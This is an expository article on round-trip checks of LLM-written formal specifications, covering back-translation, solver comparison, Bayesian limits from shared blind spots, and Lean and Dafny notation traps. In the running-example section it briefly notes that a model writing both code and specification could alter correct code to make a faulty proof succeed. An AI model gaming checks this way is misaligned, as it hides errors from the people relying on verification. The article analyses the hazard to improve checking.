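# Shared blind spots in round-trip checks of formal specifications

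## What a round-trip check does

A round-trip check tests whether a formal specification means what its author intended. A language model translates a requirement from English into a formal language, a model translates the result back into English, and then a person, a model or a solver looks for differences between the input and the output. Developers run these checks on program contracts, theorem statements and statutes translated into logic. Agreement is evidence that the specification is right, but the evidence is weaker when the two translations are likely to go wrong in the same way.

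### What a proof leaves open

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a language exact enough for a machine to reason with. For a single procedure, it is usually a contract with a precondition (what must hold when the procedure starts) and a postcondition (what must hold when it finishes). Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks these with the keywords `requires` and `ensures`. The Java Modeling Language (JML) adds the same kind of assertions to Java. A verifier tries to prove that the code meets its contract on every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody ran. Mathematicians who use proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq similarly write a theorem as a formal statement, then build a proof that the assistant checks step by step.

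Such a proof shows that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification is the right one, because the verifier isn't given the natural-language requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that has to sort a list. Its specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. The verifier accepts a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

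Experienced readers miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a Dafny contract that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two arrays. The contract requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays and allows no duplicates in the result. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because it has a one-way implication where it needed "if and only if". Automated testing exposed the fault by altering correct outputs and counting how many of the altered ones the contract rejected. This method needs examples of correct output, however, which have to come from someone who knows what the program is for.

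### Why no algorithm can settle the question

Whether two statements are equivalent is an exact question when both are formal, even if a proof is sometimes hard to find, but not when one is in English. A program that checked whether an English requirement agrees with a formal statement would first have to give the requirement a precise meaning, which means formalizing it. Its verdict would then be about its own formalization, whose faithfulness to the requirement is as uncertain as that of the original formal statement. The computer scientist Alan Perlis made this point in a 1982 epigram, which the forum thread *I'm trying to track down a Dave Parnas quote* traces to its source: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means."

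The English often has more than one possible meaning. Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4], while another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Both readings fit the words, and only the person who made the request can choose between them. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for a specification. *LTLGuard* (2026), which describes a tool for translating requirements into a logic of events over time, similarly says that nobody can fully evaluate the translation's correctness in practice, because there is no authoritative ground truth for it.

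The remaining evidence varies in strength. If an expert has already written a trusted formalization, a prover can compare a new one with it, but a new requirement has no trusted formalization. A round trip is attractive mainly because it doesn't need one.

### A running example

Take the requirement "s is the sum of the integers from 1 to n", and suppose that a model formalizes it in Lean as

`s = ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, i`

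The sign ∑ stands for a sum, as in ordinary mathematics. The part before the comma gives the values that i takes, and the part after it gives the term to add, here i itself. `Finset` is the name for finite sets in Mathlib, the library that Lean's users maintain, and `Finset.range n` is the set of natural numbers from 0 to n − 1.

For n = 4, the formula adds 0, 1, 2 and 3 to get 6, but the required sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. In general, the formula gives n(n − 1)/2 instead of the intended n(n + 1)/2, so it falls short by n and is correct only at n = 0. Starting at 0 doesn't change the sum. The error is the missing last term, which `Finset.range (n + 1)` would include.

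Lean raises no error here because the formula is well formed and its types match. A user can even prove theorems about it. As a postcondition, it would accept a loop that stops one step early and reject a loop that correctly computes 10. A model that writes both the code and the specification could then change the correct loop into an incorrect one to make the proof succeed.

### Text comparison

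A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same thing as its natural-language requirement. The checks below involve up to three roles. The *formalizer* is the model or person that turns the requirement into a formal statement. The *back-translator*, which many papers call the informalizer, is the model, person or ordinary program that turns the formal statement back into natural language. The *judge* is the model or person that decides whether two statements mean the same thing.

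In a text comparison, the check runs as follows:

1. The formalizer reads the requirement *x* and writes the formal statement *y*.
2. The back-translator reads *y*, with any definitions needed to understand it, and writes an English description *x′*.
3. The judge reads *x* and *x′* and decides whether they mean the same.

In the running example, *x* is the sentence about the sum from 1 to n, *y* is the Lean formula, and *x′* is the sentence the back-translator writes for that formula. The judge does not need to know Lean.

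The back-translation should be *blind*, meaning that the back-translator has not seen *x*. An alternative to a round trip is a *direct judge*, a model that reads *x* and *y* side by side and gives a verdict. Amster and colleagues object that seeing the requirement biases the judge, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is likely to interpret the formal text as describing sorting. A back-translator that had seen the requirement could be biased in the same way.

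A judge can give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system that generates several candidate JML assertions for one English sentence and has a model describe each candidate in English. A judge then checks whether each clause of the description has a counterpart in the original sentence, and vice versa, and gives a score of up to 1. Monty repeats the scoring and discards candidates whose average score falls below a threshold, which was 0.6 in the experiments.

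One of their examples concerns inserting an element into a Java list. The requirement is that, if the index is valid, the inserted element will be at that index afterwards. One candidate covered only indexes *less than* the old size of the list, although Java also allows insertion at the end, where the index equals the size. The back-translation reproduced the words "less than", the judge flagged the missing case, and the candidate scored 0.525. Another candidate scored a full 1.0 even though its equality test did not handle empty (null) elements. The back-translation rendered the test simply as "equals", so comparing the texts did not reveal the fault. Monty found it by running the assertion on generated inputs.

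### Formal comparison

The other form carries the trip one step further, so that both ends of the comparison are formal:

1. The formalizer reads *x* and writes *y*.
2. The back-translator reads *y* and writes *x′*.
3. A formalizer, often the same model in a fresh session, reads *x′* alone and writes a second formal statement *y′*.
4. A solver or prover tries to establish whether *y* and *y′* are equivalent.

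Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use this form on Texas statutes. To compare *y* and *y′* without relying on a language model's judgment, they use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any interpretation makes a set of logical formulas true. They give the solver the claim that *y* and *y′* differ. If no interpretation satisfies the claim, the two are equivalent; if one does, the solver can return it as a counterexample.

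The solver can only match formulas that use the same vocabulary, so Amrollahi and colleagues fix a list of declared concepts for each body of law and include it in every prompt. But if the list cannot express a distinction in the statute, *y* and *y′* will both lack it.

For theorem statements, the corresponding test is to derive each statement from the other. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026), a benchmark for translation between proof assistants, applied this test to 322 machine translations that Lean had accepted as well formed, comparing each with a reference statement. It established equivalence for 174 of them (54%). Some of the others may also be equivalent, because the automatic proof search was limited. *ITPEVAL* also reports an exploratory round trip on 100 competition problems, which checked only whether the proof assistant accepted the first and last formal statements.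 This is a weaker test than a formal comparison, because two accepted statements can still mean different things.

| | Text comparison | Formal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | *x* → *y* → *x′* | *x* → *y* → *x′* → *y′* |
| Artifacts under comparison | *x* and *x′*, both in natural language | *y* and *y′*, both formal |
| Who or what compares | a judge | a solver or prover |
| Artifact left out of the comparison | *y* | *x* |

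Neither form compares *x* with *y*, the pair whose agreement is at issue. A text comparison uses *x′* as a stand-in for *y*. A formal comparison does not use *x* after the first step, so proving *y* and *y′* equivalent with a solver does not show that either matches *x*. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two formal statements may share a meaning that the requirement does not have, and they describe agreement as necessary but not sufficient. Agreement is necessary for the whole loop to have preserved meaning, but not for *y* to be faithful, because the back-translator can garble a faithful *y* and make it fail the check. Their system therefore diagnoses which step went wrong after each disagreement.

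### Where the method came from

The idea grew out of a difference in difficulty between translating English into formal mathematics and translating it back. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for code, on mathematics in Isabelle. Codex perfectly formalized 38 of 150 competition problems written in English, about 25%. In the reverse direction, it translated 38 formal theorems, lemmas and definitions chosen by an Isabelle expert. Of the 38 translations, 36 were coherent and 29 (76%) were more or less correct.

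Wu, Jiang and colleagues measured the two rates differently. They tested the reverse direction on more advanced material and judged it by a looser standard, because they assumed a human reader who would supply obvious context and correct evident slips. For instance, they accepted a sentence that placed two points in the same connected part of the plane, where the context called for the same connected part of the plane with a certain curve removed. This leniency suits an explanation for mathematicians, but it is a hazard in a check because a reader who silently repairs the English may also repair a fault that came from the formal statement. Wu, Jiang and colleagues proposed back-translation for a different purpose, which was to produce pairs of formal and informal text for training.

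Ying, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the round-trip check as a filter in *Lean Workbook*. They fine-tuned one model to translate in both directions between English and Lean, and applied it to 327,870 problems from a mathematics contest forum. Lean accepted 205,079 of the resulting statements. The same model translated these back into English, and a second model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, compared each original problem with its back-translation and labelled the pair "same" or "different". Only 57,231 statements passed, a little over a quarter of those Lean had accepted.

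The team then checked samples from each common topic by hand. In total, 85 of the 95 statements were correct, and weighting the topics by size gives 93.5%. That is a good rate for an automatic pipeline, but it is not due to the filter alone, because human experts had corrected typical failures over six rounds of retraining. Some kinds of error persisted. The model could turn a problem whose answer is "the maximum of *a* is 10" into just the inequality *a* ≤ 10, which is also true if *a* never exceeds 3. Even after the last round, it handled problems of this kind correctly only about half the time.

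Later pipelines use the same design. *FMC* (2025) also sends the result of a failed comparison back to the formalizer for another attempt. Of the 2026 systems, Monty uses text comparison for JML, and claimcheck uses it for Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The system by Amrollahi and colleagues uses formal comparison.

### The worry about shared mistakes

All of these checks use one translation to expose a mistake in the other, so they miss a mistake that both translators make. For example, a model that wrongly treats `Finset.range n` as running from 1 to n may use it to formalize the running example's requirement and then translate it back as the sum from 1 to n. The result would be a *false acceptance*, an unfaithful formal statement that passes the check. A *shared blind spot* is a mistake that two steps of a check tend to make on the same item and in the same way.

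There are reasons to expect some of these. In Lean Workbook, a single model translated in both directions, and it was trained on the same pairs of English and Lean for both. Separate models can have the same problem. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a different model for each direction, but both learned from FineLeanCorpus, a collection of about 509,000 pairs. If a wrong pairing is common in that collection, both models can learn it. The formalizer is then trained further, with a reward based on the similarity between the original problem and the back-translation, while the back-translator stays fixed. If the formalizer corrects an error that the back-translator also makes, this doesn't raise its reward and may lower it, because the back-translator could put the corrected formula in less familiar words.

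Running each translation in a fresh session does not remove shared blind spots. Amrollahi and colleagues make every translation a separate call with no memory of the others, so the back-translator cannot simply repeat the original requirement. But the same model answers every call within a run, so if it has learned the wrong meaning for a symbol, that error is present in every session.

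## When agreement counts as evidence

The argument for trusting a round trip has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful formal statement usually passes the check.
2. An unfaithful one usually fails it.
3. So a pass is evidence that the statement is faithful.

The premise about unfaithful statements matters most. A judge that answered "same" to every pair would pass all the faithful statements, but its approval would be no evidence of faithfulness, because it would pass all the unfaithful ones too. A very strict judge might pass only 30% of the faithful statements and 1% of the unfaithful ones. It would reject most of the faithful statements, but its approval would be strong evidence, because a faithful statement would be thirty times as likely to pass as an unfaithful one.

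Shared mistakes undermine this premise. In the running example, the faulty `Finset.range n` passes if the formalizer and the back-translator both misread it as running from 1 to n. The judge would then reject the correct formula, which uses `Finset.range (n + 1)`, because the same back-translator would describe it as a sum from 1 to n + 1.

### Hidden errors and missed errors

Let *a* be the probability that a faithful statement passes, and *b* the probability that an unfaithful one does. Bayes' theorem then gives

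odds of faithfulness after a pass = odds before the check × *a*/*b*

The fraction *a*/*b* is the *likelihood ratio*. At 9, a pass multiplies the odds by nine. At 1, it leaves them where they were.

In a text comparison, an unfaithful statement can pass in two ways. Its error may be *hidden*, meaning that the back-translation does not show it. Let *h* be the share of unfaithful statements whose errors are hidden. If the error is visible, the judge may still miss it, with probability *j*. So

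*b* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*j*

Suppose that 70 of every 100 formal statements are faithful, that the check passes 90% of those (*a* = 0.9), and that the judge misses one visible error in ten (*j* = 0.1). These values are illustrative, not measured. The check then passes 63 faithful statements, whatever *h* is. The number of unfaithful statements that pass alongside them depends heavily on *h*:

| *h* | Unfaithful statements that pass, out of 30 | *b* | *a*/*b* | Probability of faithfulness after a pass | Highest possible ratio, 1/*h* |
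|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.955 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.19 | 4.7 | 0.917 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 13.8 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 27.3 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.1 |

If the back-translation hides no errors, a pass raises the probability that the specification is faithful from 0.7 to 0.955. If it hides 40% of the errors, a pass raises the probability only to 0.82. If it hides 90%, the probability stays at about 0.7 after a pass.

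The last column follows from the formula because *a* cannot exceed 1 and *b* cannot be smaller than *h*, so *a*/*b* cannot exceed 1/*h*. A better judge lowers *j* but does not change this limit. At *h* = 0.4, replacing the judge with one that never misses a visible error raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.84. Even if the check also stopped rejecting faithful statements, the probability would reach only 0.85.

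The formula assumes that every hidden error passes. A judge that wrongly rejects one faithful statement in ten might well reject one hidden error in ten too, because their back-translations look alike. That would raise the third row to 0.83, but the ratio still could not exceed 1/*h*.

A back-translator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to *h*, which depends on how it performs on the statements that this particular formalizer gets wrong. In the third row, 12 of the 30 unfaithful statements have hidden errors. If the back-translator describes everything else correctly, it is right about 88 statements in 100 but hides 40% of the errors the check is meant to find.

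### Why formal comparison needs a different argument

A formal comparison uses a solver to compare the two formal statements, so it doesn't rely on a fallible judge, but visible errors can still pass. Suppose the first formalizer wrongly writes `Finset.range n`. The back-translator correctly describes it as running from 0 to n − 1, and the second formalizer correctly translates that description back into `Finset.range n`. The two formulas match, so the wrong formula passes even though both later translations were correct.

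When both formalizations drop a condition, only the first needs to have made an error. An accurate back-translation of the first formalization will also lack the condition, so the second formalization will too. Amrollahi and colleagues instead describe this case as an error that affects both stages in the same way.

Agreement can still be indirect evidence that a formalization is correct. Some rules are hard to translate at any stage, so a model that formalizes them badly is also likely to formalize them inconsistently. Amrollahi and colleagues examined the 26 rules that none of their repair methods brought into agreement. In some, the fixed vocabulary lacked a needed concept and the two formalizations used different substitutes. Others had nested conditions, exceptions, or numerical thresholds that depended on another quantity. If hard rules tend to fail the check, a pass suggests that the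 rule was easy and that the formalizer probably got it right.

This reasoning supports only a modest conclusion, and it doesn't cover cases where a model is consistently wrong about a rule that seems easy. In a check by one of the paper's authors, 1 of 14 passing formalizations had a fault, compared with 3 of 11 failing ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is based on only a few rules.

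### Repeating the check

Repeating a check with the same model can catch more of the visible errors, but it doesn't catch the hidden ones. Suppose a statement must pass three text comparisons, all with the same model, and take *h* = 0.4 again. If the judge's oversights are independent, the probability that a visible error gets through falls from 0.1 to 0.1³ = 0.001. Hidden errors still get through because the back-translator misreads the formula in the same way each time, so *b* falls only from 0.46 to 0.4006.

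Requiring three passes also gives faithful statements three chances to fail. If those false rejections are independent, *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.9³ = 0.729, and the probability of faithfulness after three passes is 0.81, slightly lower than after one. If the same faithful statements fail every time, *a* stays at 0.9 and the probability rises to 0.84. Requiring two passes out of three also gives 0.84. None of these rules can exceed the limit of 0.85, because repeating the check does not catch hidden errors. Without hidden errors, three passes would raise the probability to 0.999.

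Many systems instead retry after a failure and accept the first success. Allowing three independent attempts raises *a* to 0.999, but it also raises the probability that a visible error passes to 0.271. At *h* = 0.4, the probability of faithfulness after a pass is again about 0.81.

The repair loop of Amrollahi and colleagues resembles this design, except that a diagnosis guides each new attempt. When Claude handled every step for the traffic rules, 67 of 150 passed at first and 128 passed after up to three rounds of repair. A pass after a repair is hard to interpret because only some repairs correct the original formalization. The diagnosis attributed the failure to the re-formalization step 55% of the time. A repair at that step changes only *y′*, so the user receives the same formalization that had just failed.

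### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have debated the same problem using witnesses in place of translators. In 1946, C. I. Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One such report may count for little, but Lewis argued that their agreement makes the story highly probable, because "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so two false witnesses would rarely choose the same one.

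This is an argument that *b* is small, and it works when mistakes are unrelated. Someone who misreads `Finset.range n` might take it to run from 1 to n, from 1 to n + 1, or from 2 to n. Only the first misreading turns the faulty formula back into the requirement, so two unrelated mistakes would seldom cancel. But if a model has learned one particular misreading, two calls to it will produce that same misreading every time.

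Lewis saw that the argument depends on the witnesses being independent. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) quotes his remark that unreliable reporters would otherwise serve the truth whenever they "fudged their stories into agreement". Lewis also thought that each witness needed some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), which defends the view that beliefs can gain justification from fitting together even if none has any on its own. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, however little each witness's word is worth alone.

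Olsson answered by giving independence an exact meaning. Let *A* be the claim and let *E₁* and *E₂* be the two witnesses' reports that it is true. The reports are *conditionally independent* if, once the truth or falsity of *A* is settled, learning about *E₁* does not change the probability of *E₂*:

P(*E₂* | *E₁*, *A*) = P(*E₂* | *A*) and P(*E₂* | *E₁*, not *A*) = P(*E₂* | not *A*)

Under this condition, the likelihood ratios of the two reports multiply, so two reports with a ratio of 3 each have a joint ratio of 9. A report that is worthless alone has a ratio of 1, and any number of such reports still has a joint ratio of 1. On this definition, agreement can amplify credibility the reports already have but cannot create it, so Lewis was right and BonJour was wrong.

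Olsson also considers witnesses who influence each other. If one copies the other, the second report adds nothing, a result he credits to Alvin Goldman. A slight influence reduces the value of their agreement without removing it. Most round trips probably involve partial dependence, where the degree of dependence matters more than whether there is any.

Philosophers still dispute how to define independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis used a weaker definition, under which BonJour's position is consistent. Michael Huemer published the first proof against BonJour in 1997 but now considers it mistaken. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he points out that the proof had to assume conditional independence. He prefers a different condition, that *E₂* is more probable given *E₁* and *A* than given *E₁* and the falsity of *A*.

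Both conditions have a counterpart in a round trip. Let *A* be the claim that a formal statement is faithful, *E₁* the fact that the formalizer offered it as a translation, and *E₂* the fact that the back-translation matched the requirement. Huemer's condition then means that *a* is greater than *b*, which is the minimum for a useful check. Conditional independence is stronger, and implies that the back-translator would hide this formalizer's errors no more often than anyone else's. Using the same model to translate in both directions is likely to violate conditional independence.

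### One instrument or several

Two different sources may not always be better than one source used twice. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) report in a preprint that a hypothesis sometimes gets more support from one instrument than from several independent ones. Their later paper, *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002), studied how far positive results from unreliable instruments support a hypothesis.

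For example, suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer. Otherwise it answers "yes" with probability 20%, regardless of the truth. The table gives the likelihood ratio of its "yes" answers.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| One "yes" | 2.25 |
| One "yes" from each of two independent instruments | 5.1 |
| Two from the same instrument, with fresh random errors each time | 7.25 |
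| Two from the same instrument, with a fixed fault | 2.25 |

An instrument that gave random results would rarely return "yes" twice, so a second "yes" is evidence that the instrument is reliable, which also makes the first "yes" more credible. This effect disappears if an unreliable instrument has a fixed fault that makes it repeat its first result. A shared blind spot is a fixed fault, so Bovens and Hartmann's result gives little reason to trust agreement between two runs of the same model.

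Two sources can also be independent in some respects and dependent in others. According to François Claveau, Bovens and Hartmann consider evidence varied to the extent that its parts do not share possible reasons for being unreliable. Claveau gives the example of two experiments, OPERA and ICARUS, that tested whether neutrinos can travel faster than light. They used different detectors but the same beam from CERN. ICARUS could therefore expose a fault in OPERA's detector, but a fault in the beam might have made both results wrong. Similarly, a second language model may have different weights from the first but have learned from the same faulty examples.

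Closer agreement does not always mean a higher probability of truth. Bovens and Hartmann constructed two sets of three claims for which the more probable set depends on how reliable the sources are (summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). No measure of coherence can therefore rank every set of reports by its probability, even when the sources are conditionally independent and equally credible. Similarly, when a system scores the match between a requirement and its back-translation, a score of 0.95 is good evidence of faithfulness only if unfaithful statements rarely score as high.

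### Separate calls and independent errors

Developers of round-trip checks often use "independent" to mean that separate calls to a model share no context. For example, Amrollahi and colleagues describe their separate calls as "mutually independent". *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that tests whether Dafny code, its contract and its English description agree. The system runs the back-translation and the comparison in independent calls to GPT-4, so that the text is judged without the context in which it was generated. But the paper makes an exception to this independence for "bias inherent in the model".

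The exception matters because separate calls rule out only communication between them. The calls can still share a source of error, just as two witnesses kept in separate rooms may both have read the same mistaken newspaper report.

Suppose that a model always misreads the same 10% of items and gets the rest right. Used as both formalizer and back-translator, it makes mistakes on the same 10% in both roles, even though every call starts with an empty memory. If the mistakes were independent, both calls would be wrong on only 1% of items. If the user already knew which items the model misreads, the result of one call would give no further information about the other. But the user doesn't know this, so they can't treat the second call as fresh evidence.

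Two good witnesses often agree because the same events cause both reports, so full independence, in which the reports are unrelated even before anyone knows the truth, is undesirable. If each witness is independently right 90% of the time, and a claim is as likely to be true as false, both will affirm it 41% of the time, whereas unrelated reports would do so 25% of the time. The extra agreement makes their testimony valuable. A round trip similarly needs translations that agree because both follow the meaning of the formal text. Only the dependence that remains once the truth is given is harmful.

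Clover's results show some of that remaining dependence. If the six tests were independent, their pass rates on 60 correct programs would imply that 59% of the programs passed all six, but 75% did. Sun and colleagues explain that the easier programs tended to pass every test. Since every program was correct, differences in correctness cannot account for the link between the tests. Difficulty can also lead different models to fail on the same items.

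### Clover's model of a reconstruction test

Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical account of when agreement should be trustworthy. In five of Clover's six tests, called *reconstruction tests*, GPT-4 reads one of the three components, such as the contract, and writes a new version of another, such as the description. The system then compares the new version with the original. In the sixth, Dafny's verifier checks the code against the contract.

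The model in their appendix covers one reconstruction test at a time, here the step from a contract *y* to an English description *x*. Descriptions with the same meaning form a group, and each contract is consistent with at most one group. Given *y*, the language model may produce descriptions with various meanings, but one meaning, its *usual reading* of *y*, is more probable than any other. The test samples one description from the language model and accepts if it means the same as *x*. For simplicity, Sun and colleagues assume that this comparison makes no mistakes.

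They then make two assumptions. The first, *consistency alignment*, is that the usual reading of *y* matches *x* with a probability *c₁* close to 1 if *y* is faithful to *x*, and with a probability *c₀* close to 0 if it is not.

*Concentration* limits how much the outputs vary around the usual reading, and it holds with probability at least *p*, which is close to 1. If a pair is faithful and its usual reading is right, at least a share *l* of the outputs must express that reading, where *l* can be as low as 30%. If a pair is unfaithful and its usual reading does not match *x*, no other meaning may have more than a negligible share *u* of the outputs.

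From these assumptions they derive a lower bound on the probability of accepting a faithful pair and an upper bound on that of accepting an unfaithful one:

*a* ≥ *l* · *p* · *c₁*

*b* ≤ *c₀* + (1 − *c₀*)(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c₀*) · *p* · *u*

The second bound has the same form as *h* + (1 − *h*)*j*, with *h* replaced by *c₀*, the probability that the model's usual reading of a wrong contract is exactly what the requirement asked for. The remaining terms account for unlucky draws instead of the judge's oversights, which *j* covered. With *l* = 0.9, *p* = 0.98, *c₁* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a likelihood ratio of about 17 if *c₀* is 0.02, but only about 2 if *c₀* is 0.4.

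When one model both writes the contract and describes it, the assumption about *c₀* may not hold. Sun and colleagues define *c₀* over whatever pairs the test is applied to, and those pairs depend on who wrote the contracts. If a person deletes a condition from a correct contract, a competent model will probably detect the mismatch with the description. If the model wrote the faulty contract itself, it presumably chose wording that it interprets as *x*, so its usual reading of the contract is likely to be *x* again. The unfaithful pairs are therefore disproportionately ones that the model misreads.

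A model that confidently misreads a symbol gives nearly the same answer every time, so it satisfies the concentration assumption very well. For the same reason, drawing more outputs cannot help. Sun and colleagues suggest repeating a test and accepting if any attempt succeeds, which makes up for a low *l* but leaves the term *c₀* in the bound on *b* unchanged.

The Clover paper discusses this problem in its limitations section. If the description, the contract and the code all miss the same edge case, Clover cannot detect it. The paper argues that such cases should be rare because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing will tend to share human understanding. This is a reasonable defence of *c₁*, since it suggests that the model usually reads contracts correctly, but a weaker defence of *c₀*, which concerns only contracts that are already wrong.

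Clover's experiments give some direct evidence, but they are a weak test of whether a check that uses GPT-4 misses GPT-4's own mistakes, because most of the incorrect examples contain planted errors. Sun and colleagues regard these as harder to reject than ordinary mistakes, since they chose only errors that the Dafny verifier would miss.

A smaller experiment comes closer. GPT-4 wrote both code and contract from the description alone, making 20 attempts at each of 60 programs, and produced at least one correct answer for 41 of them. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of those 41 and never accepted an incorrect one, although GPT-4 also performed the reconstructions. So *c₀* need not be high just because the same model writes the answers and performs the reconstructions. However, the programs were textbook exercises, on which GPT-4 may have had few fixed misconceptions. Clover also required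 each answer to pass all six tests, including the verifier's proof and a comparison of program outputs on prepared inputs. The other tests could therefore catch an error that the contract-to-description test missed, a protection that a round trip alone lacks.

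## Errors that a round trip cannot show

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a text comparison to audit three large Lean projects written by AI agents. Their back-translator saw only the Lean code, and they told the judge that for this reason "any agreement is evidence of faithful formalization".

Hiding the requirement from the back-translator stops it from copying the requirement. But an unfaithful formal statement can still pass the check if both translators misread the notation in the same way, if the English back-translation repeats an ambiguity, if the back-translator adds a clause that the formal text lacks, or if the judge misreads the requirement the same way the formalizer did.

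### The running example in a text comparison

A correct back-translator describes the faulty sum over `Finset.range n` as "the sum of the integers from 0 to n − 1". The judge rejects the formula because the last term is missing.

A back-translator that shares the formalizer's mistake writes "s is the sum of the integers from 1 to n" instead. This matches the requirement word for word, so even a perfect judge would accept it.

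### Both translators misread the notation

Matching mistakes can arise in many places in Lean because some familiar symbols behave in unfamiliar ways. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean and Mathlib assign values to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined.

| Lean expression | Value in Lean | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| `2 - 3` in the natural numbers | 0 | −1 |
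| `7 / 2` in the natural numbers | 3 | 3.5 |
| `1 / 0` in the real numbers | 0 | undefined |
| `Real.sqrt (-1)` | 0 | undefined in the real numbers |
| `sInf ∅`, the least element of an empty set of natural numbers | 0 | does not exist |

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for hazards of this sort in 13 editions of five Lean problem collections, about 10,000 statements in all. For each suspicious operation, their program tries to prove that it is safe, for example that a denominator is never zero. It found no proof for 1,518 divisions and similar operations, or for 796 subtractions of natural numbers. Some of these warnings are false alarms and the editions overlap, so the counts are not error rates.

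One of the confirmed errors is in a problem about two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. So M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, and M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout. For b = 1, 2 and 3, the difference b² − 4b should be −3, −4 and −3, but Lean makes it 0 each time. N then becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, a proper subset of M, so the Lean statement that M is a proper subset of N is false.

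Ammanamanchi and colleagues give no back-translation of this statement, but one that hides the error is easy to write: "The set of numbers a² + 1 is a proper subset of the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive natural numbers." This follows the Lean text symbol by symbol, but readers of English take a minus sign to mean ordinary subtraction, so they will read it as the original problem instead of the Lean statement.

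Even a back-translator that can state Lean's rule correctly could write that sentence. To reveal the error, it has to include the rule in its description, perhaps by adding that negative differences count as 0. Doing this at every minus sign would also clutter the descriptions of faithful statements, and the judge might reject some of those statements.

Truncated subtraction is especially easy to overlook inside an absolute value, according to *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies errors in machine-written Lean statements. As a constructed example, take the requirement "the natural numbers a and b differ by at most 1", formalized as

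`|((a - b : ℕ) : ℝ)| ≤ 1`

Lean subtracts in the natural numbers, where 3 − 5 is 0, before it takes the absolute value. The specification therefore accepts a = 3 and b = 5, although they differ by 2. A back-translator that writes "the absolute difference between a and b is at most 1" hides the error.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that assumes that, for every positive integer n, the terms of a sequence at positions dividing n add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version omits "positive". Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence can satisfy the assumption, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. If the translation back into English said "for every natural number n", a reader who starts the natural numbers at 1 would miss the error. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems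 stated in Lean, cites four corrections as examples of mistakes about types and operators, such as forgetting that zero is included.

Specialists can also pass on misreadings. An appendix by Ammanamanchi and colleagues gives the logarithm of every negative number as 0, but Mathlib uses the logarithm of the number's absolute value, so `Real.log (-2)` equals log 2. If a formalizer and a back-translator both learned from lists with this mistake, they would misread the function in the same way.

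Other formal languages have similar traps. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) notes that i never reaches hi in the Dafny loop `for i := lo to hi`. A back-translator that writes "for i from lo to hi" repeats Dafny's words but suggests one iteration too many. Monty's Java example, in which the word "equals" hid a faulty equality test, is a published case of the same problem.

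A convention misread in only one step usually causes a false alarm. It hides an error only if the misreading happens to reverse the formalizer's mistake. Meek and colleagues checked 20 verdicts from a direct judge and disagreed with two. In both, the judge had misunderstood a Mathlib convention and rejected a faithful statement. In one case, the textbook called a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition, `PowerBounded M a`, takes the constant M as an input, and a user states separately that a suitable M exists. The judge mistook M for an extra condition.

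### The English repeats an ambiguity

Mirchev and colleagues asked a model for a Dafny method that "finds the first odd value in an array". It wrote a method that returns a number called `odd`, with a contract that includes

`ensures arr[odd] % 2 != 0`

Here `odd` is a position in the array. Another reader might expect it to be the value itself, which would require `odd % 2 != 0` and a condition linking `odd` to the array. Given [4, 7, 9], the method returns 7 if `odd` is a value but 1 if it is a position, because Dafny counts positions from 0.

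Suppose the user wanted the value 7, but the formal specification returns its position. If the back-translator writes "returns the position of the first odd element", the user can spot the problem. If it writes "finds the first odd value in the array" (a constructed example), the text matches the request exactly. This can happen even if both translators understood the formal language, because the sentence can describe a contract that returns the value or one that returns the position.

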